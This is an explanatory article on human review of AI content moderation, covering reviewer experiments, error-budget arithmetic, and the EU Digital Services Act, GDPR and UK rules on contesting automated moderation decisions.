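Two other experiments found that the form of help matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the model's answer was right but did not change significantly when it was wrong. In *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, after seeing how one group of annotators had labelled them. Their accuracy was about 48% with a model's prediction and 50% without it. Pointing out cues that the annotators had missed raised it to 61%.

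Most of these participants were not moderators. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 experienced Snapchat moderators, who each judged 2,400 posts. They took about 18 seconds per post on average, and 1.3 seconds less when the target of the abuse and the abusive words were marked. Showing a standard description of the rule saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed their accuracy, even on hateful posts where the explanation was wrong.

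Trained moderators may therefore be harder to mislead than crowd workers. But the explanations in this experiment were short labels and policy text, whereas language models can write persuasive prose. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* describes research in which fluent writing made moderators more likely to rate incorrect explanations as acceptable. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), model-written analysis did not significantly change people's accuracy or how much they relied on an AI's recommendations.

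### Where to spend 20,000 reviews

Suppose a model makes a million decisions and gets 50,000 of them (5%) wrong. Reviewers have time to look at 20,000 decisions. If 10,000 of those are wrong and the reviewers fix 80% of the errors, they correct 8,000 and leave 42,000. Even perfect reviewers would leave the 40,000 errors they never saw.

Reviewers can also add errors. If they wrongly overturned 10% of the 10,000 correct decisions they saw, they would create 1,000 new mistakes and leave 43,000 in total.

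The number of errors reviewers fix depends heavily on how the platform chooses cases for review. Suppose the model removed 100,000 of the million posts, 30,000 of them wrongly, and left up the other 900,000, of which 20,000 were violations. The table compares four ways of choosing cases, again assuming reviewers fix 80% of the errors they see. The appeals row uses rates close to YouTube's in mid-2020, when users appealed about 3% of removals and won half of those appeals.

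| What people review | Cases reviewed | Errors seen | Errors fixed | What they can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removals, before they take effect | 20,000 | 6,000 | 4,800 | Violations the model leaves up |
| Appeals against removals | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 | Uncontested removals and violations left up |
| A random sample of decisions | 20,000 | 1,000 | 800 | Errors outside the sample |
| The model's least certain decisions | 20,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | Mistakes the model is confident about |

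Reviewing uncertain cases fixes the most errors here, but it depends on confidence scores that reflect the model's real chance of being wrong, and many models' scores don't. Even with perfect scores, at most about half of the reviewed yes-or-no labels would be wrong, because the model would choose the other label whenever that one was more likely to be right.

In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking test, the model's labels were uncertain for 15% of the sentences, which contained nearly half of its errors. Sending those sentences to people and taking their majority vote raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people could also see the model's evidence, accuracy reached 91.3%.

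Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) asked 1,854 Americans and six reasoning models which of two posts was more likely to break a policy. It found that people's response times and the amount of text the models generated varied similarly with difficulty. Reviewers who fix 80% of errors on ordinary posts might therefore fix a smaller share on uncertain ones. In the DeepMind test, the unaided majority vote was right on 71% of the uncertain sentences.

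A model that applies a rule incorrectly can make the same error every time with high confidence. If it labels all photographs of mastectomy scars as nudity, none of those removals will look uncertain, but some of the affected users will appeal, and a random sample may include a few of the cases. The 20,000 random checks would fix only 800 errors directly, but staff could use them to estimate the overall error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. The checks could also lead staff to correct the policy prompt, which might prevent thousands of similar mistakes.

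Of these methods, only reviewing removals in advance spares the user a wrongful removal altogether. However, it would leave 14,000 real violations up until a reviewer reached them. That delay might be acceptable for a borderline insult but not for a credible threat. A mistaken account suspension can deprive someone of their livelihood, so a platform could hide the disputed post immediately and have a person decide whether to suspend the account.

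The platform also decides how many reviews it can afford. At the Snapchat moderators' speed, 20,000 reviews would take about 100 hours, and a million would take about 5,000. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates what additional reviewers could have achieved at Twitter (now X). The study used 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 that trained native speakers had labelled. Five months after they were posted, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

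None of the models tested in one study could identify hate speech reliably enough to be used without human review. GPT-5.1 caught most of it only by also flagging large amounts of harmless material. But older classifiers ranked tweets well enough that about half of the hateful ones were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In a simulation, human moderators started with the tweets that had the highest combination of risk score and early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter reportedly had, this would have reduced users' exposure to hate speech by about a quarter, averaged over six languages.

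Preventing 80% of exposure would have cost an estimated 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages studied. Tonneau and colleagues deliberately assumed a slow review process, so the real costs could be lower. Results varied widely between languages. About 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce exposure in German, but at least ten times as many would have been needed for Arabic.

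### A hearing, and someone to answer for the decision

Counting corrected errors leaves out the user's side of a decision. Huang (2024) argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* that platforms should aim for legitimacy more than accuracy, because they exercise power over people's speech without a constitution or an election to justify it. They also can't get every decision right, because people from different cultures reasonably disagree about which decisions are correct. Even judges often disagree, with at least one dissenting opinion in 26 of the 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided over 20 years.

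Huang therefore wants platforms to treat easy and hard cases differently. Easy cases have a clear answer, so users are entitled to a quick, accurate and transparent decision. In hard cases, the platform should give good reasons and let the user take part. He thinks models can contribute most by separating hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, finding context for reviewers and helping users make their case. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a research survey, similarly recommends saving human effort for cases that need subjective judgement.

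The Supreme Court comparison probably exaggerates how often moderation is this difficult, because the court mostly hears cases that have already divided other judges. Accuracy still matters in hard cases, because a user whose video of an air raid is wrongly removed loses the video even if they appreciate a thoughtful explanation.

A more practical objection is that adding a person may not produce the reasons or the participation that Huang wants. A reviewer who decides on a post in 18 seconds without hearing from its author has not given that author a hearing. If the reviewer saw the model's label first, the decision may not even be an independent check. Using a model to tell users which rule is at issue, collect their explanations of what the post meant and pass them to someone with time to read them would come closer to Huang's standard.

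Appeals can provide this kind of hearing. When a YouTube creator appeals, a person reviews the video and either upholds or reverses the removal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. The creator may be able to provide information that was not available to the model or the first reviewer, such as that an apparent threat was a line from a play. But if the appeal form has no space for an explanation, the platform loses that information, even if a person reads every appeal.

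YouTube's figures offer only indirect evidence of how users regard automated decisions. Users appealed 2.7% of removals before the company relied more on software and 2.9% afterwards, although their appeals became twice as likely to succeed. They may not have cared whether a person made the decision, or may not have known. Some may have had less reason to appeal because YouTube was issuing fewer strikes. Others may have thought the process unfair but not appealed because they expected to fail, so a low appeal rate doesn't show that users accepted the decisions.

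Someone also has to answer for mistakes. A model can't do this, and a contract reviewer who must follow guidelines they can't change can do little more. Whoever is accountable needs the authority to reverse a decision, explain it and change the rule or system that caused it. They don't have to review every post, but they need appeals and random checks to find out what is going wrong. In 2020, Mohan publicly explained YouTube's extra removals as the company brought reviewers back.

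## What European law requires of human review

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets a platform remove a post without human review. The user then has the right to contest the removal in several ways, but the platform must involve a person only if the user complains. These rights apply whether the post is illegal or only breaks the platform's own policy. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced platforms' own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

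### From removal to complaint

Suppose a woman in Belgium posts a photograph of her mastectomy scars. The platform's policy allows such pictures, but its model labels this one as nudity and removes it.

The Act's text, published by the Council of the EU, mentions decisions taken "exclusively by automated means". The platform must explain in its terms how it uses algorithms and human review, and apply its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately (Article 14). Automation is already normal for this kind of content. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that automation accounted for 94% of adult nudity removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, compared with 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement.

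The platform must give the woman a statement of reasons by the time the removal takes effect (Article 17). The platform must explain in the statement which rule the photograph breaks and why, and how she can challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether it used automated means to find the photograph or to decide on it. The same duty applies if a platform demotes a post, stops payments for it or suspends an account for breaking the rules.

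Platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million of them from eight platforms in the second half of 2025. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, although it made practically all of them on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their own reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. The database therefore does not reliably show how many removals were made without a person seeing the content.

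Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, a user whose post was removed has at least six months to complain to the platform, online and free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, infers that a platform has to keep a removed post during the complaint period, because otherwise it could not restore the post. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

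Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that very large platforms wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they published outcomes in the second half of 2025. The rate was 46% for TikTok and about 10% for YouTube. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly filing "manifestly unfounded" complaints, compared with 7.0 million complaints in total. The Act provides for such suspensions after a warning, but at that scale they could discourage people with good cases from complaining.

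### Must a person read every complaint?

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of automated means". The Act does not define supervision, which could mean that staff examine each complaint or that they oversee a model that decides complaints.

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman defend the second reading in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They point to recital 58 in the Act's preamble, where "subject to human review" describes complaint-handling systems, not individual complaints. They also think individual review would work badly because overworked and poorly paid reviewers tend to approve whatever the software has decided. They would rather have a smaller group of well-trained experts study representative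 samples and correct the system. As an exception, they think people who lose their accounts should generally be able to communicate with a person.

Husovec reads the provision as requiring people to oversee complaint decisions, but not first decisions, and expects at minimum a proper response to the user's objections.

The article's wording favours individual review, because it applies to "the decisions, referred to in paragraph 5", which are the replies to individual complainants. If a model rejects the woman's complaint and nobody opens it, the decision looks solely automated, even if an expert checked a hundred other complaints that week. A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. Still, "supervision" suggests that a reviewer may start from a model's recommendation instead of deciding afresh.

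Individual review could then amount to one click on that recommendation, and people often adopt a label that a model shows them. Sampling could lead staff to correct the model's misreading of the exception for scars, but this woman's photograph probably wouldn't be in the sample. A platform would correct more mistakes by using both individual review and sampling than by using only one.

Griffin and Stallman also argue that reviewing every contested decision is impractical. Judging by TikTok's figures, however, it may be feasible to review the complaints people actually file. TikTok recorded 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025. Staffing figures in Social Media Today imply that TikTok then had 3,674 moderators for the EU, so each would have had about 32 complaints per working day. Reviewing these would take each moderator about ten minutes a day at 18 seconds per complaint, the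 time Snapchat's moderators took per post. It would take nearly three hours at five minutes per complaint, which is enough time to read an explanation and check the policy. That would take up much of the moderators' time, and some languages would need extra staff.

Meta already has people review another large group of cases, legal notices from the public alleging illegal content. According to its Facebook report, staff manually processed all of these notices, about 654,000 in the first half of 2025, and reused the original decision for duplicates. Under the Act, Meta could have automated those decisions if it had told the people who sent the notices that it was doing so.

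The Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, has challenged Meta's complaint system on a different point. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's preliminary view, in October 2025, that Meta's mechanisms for contesting moderation decisions did not comply. Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Without this, the woman could not tell a reviewer what the photograph showed, and a person might repeat the model's mistake. The finding is not final, and Meta can contest it.

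### Review by an outside body

The woman can also take her case to an independent dispute-settlement body certified by a national regulator (Article 21), with or without complaining to the platform first. She pays nothing or a nominal fee. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she does not have to pay the platform's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith. Husovec explains that charging platforms is meant to give them a reason to make fewer mistakes.

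The body normally has 90 days to decide, but its decision isn't binding. Either side can still go to court.

One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services, and judges whether the platform followed its own policies. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives these results for April 2025 to March 2026, counting only cases in which its staff could review the content.

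| Dispute | Decisions after review | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left content up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% |
| All | 2,907 | 59% |

In December 2025, a Czech photographer submitted a dispute over Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta restored it in March 2026.

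Most users got no such review. In 7,378 further cases, or 72% of all decisions, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform did not supply the content. The problem was worst for account suspensions, where platforms provided the relevant content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent only the user's profile text. A suspended user could therefore win the dispute without anyone outside the platform having examined the case, and still not get the account back.

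Default decisions also make overturn rates hard to compare. Platforms lost 88% of the centre's cases when defaults are included, but 59% when they are excluded. Maynard puts the overturn rate for all such bodies at 85.5% in the second half of 2025, while the European Commission gives 52% for cases closed in the first half. Different treatment of defaults may explain much of that gap.

Even the 59% depends heavily on one kind of dispute. Almost half of the reviewed decisions concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. The centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of those cases and in 48% of the others.

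None of these rates measures how often platforms make mistakes overall, because people are more likely to contest a decision they think is wrong. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly treated users take their case to an outside body, and only 0.5% of the others do, that body will receive 500 justified disputes and 475 unjustified ones. If it decides every case correctly, it will overturn 51% of the removals it reviews, although only 5% of all the platform's removals were wrong.

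Platforms also influence the sample, because a case gets a full review mainly when the platform supplies the content. Outside bodies received only 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, by Maynard's count, or about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided themselves.

Winning a case at the centre may change little. RTÉ quotes the centre as saying that platforms had rejected or not answered many of its decisions about violating posts, and that most of those posts were still online.

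### Error rates that platforms must publish

Article 15 of the Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. These should show how accurate the moderation is, which overturn rates can't do. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break the indicators down by official EU language. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* says that common templates took effect in July 2025 and that platforms published the first reports using them in February 2026.

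Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures for the second half of 2025. The last column below shows the share of tested items that must have been violations if each platform calculated all three of its figures on the same set of items.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
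| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

The implied share comes from

1 − accuracy = π × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1/precision − 1)]

where π is the share of violations among the tested items. The first term in the square brackets covers missed violations and the second covers false positives. For TikTok, this gives 0.082 = π × 0.085, so π is about 0.96.

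Facebook's systems miss almost half of the violations, but their accuracy rounds to 100% because nearly everything in the test was harmless. TikTok seems to have tested its systems mostly on violating items. On a test set like TikTok's, a system with Facebook's recall would have an accuracy of only about 54%. The two recall figures aren't comparable either, since violations that an earlier filter has picked out may be much easier to recognise than those in ordinary content.

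YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its software missed almost every violation, yet YouTube reports a recall of 99.96% for ads. Such a large gap seems more likely to come from different definitions than from different performance.

The breakdown by language could reveal problems that an average hides, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, which in Belgium would mix results for Dutch, French and German.

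The figures also combine different technologies. Meta's automated systems include limits on how fast an account can post, tools that detect copies of known violations, and AI models that can assess new material. Readers therefore can't learn much about language models alone from the totals, or from Meta's regular precision figures. Article 15 requires the reports to include the error rate of automated systems but not of human reviewers, so readers can't tell from them which makes fewer mistakes.

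Platforms published a second round of harmonised reports in August 2026. In its report, TikTok said automated systems made 94.1% of about 104 million removals without human review, according to Social Media Today.

### When data-protection law applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can also apply to the initial moderation decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing one photograph would rarely meet that test, but losing an account might, especially for someone who earns a living from it. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to a milder measure, an automated, temporary restriction by X that made an account's owner harder to find in searches.

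A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

A platform can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone approve every suspension without reviewing it. Under guidance from European data-protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a model's label might count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it.

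In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would list the situations in which companies may automate significant decisions. It would also state that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. A suspended user could then no longer argue that the platform should have used a reviewer from the start, but could still ask for one afterwards. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the change.

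The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, and its rules on automated decisions have since come into force. Companies may now automate most significant decisions, provided that they inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so approving everything unread would probably not count as human review under UK law either.

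### Labels and people outside the rules

The Digital Services Act's complaint rights depend on what a platform does with a label. Husovec notes that only the restrictions listed in Article 17 trigger these rights. Pinterest can therefore label a post as a violation to estimate how common violations are without telling the post's author, and Bing can grade a web page for a quality test without explaining the grade to the page's owner.

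It is less clear whether the rules cover quality scores in feeds. The list includes demotion, but only if the platform demotes a post for being illegal or breaking its terms. Meta reported nearly 9 million demotions of fact-checked misinformation on Facebook in half a year, and said that demotion does not indicate a violation of its Community Standards. A platform could argue that a post with a low quality score has broken no rule and that its author therefore has nothing to contest.

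People who don't complain get no human review under Article 20, even if the model was wrong. Very large platforms must assess the risks of their services and undergo an independent audit every year, and either could uncover a mistake that affects many people. But if a platform finds that its model has been wrongly removing photographs of mastectomy scars, the Act doesn't expressly require it to look for the photographs already removed and restore them.
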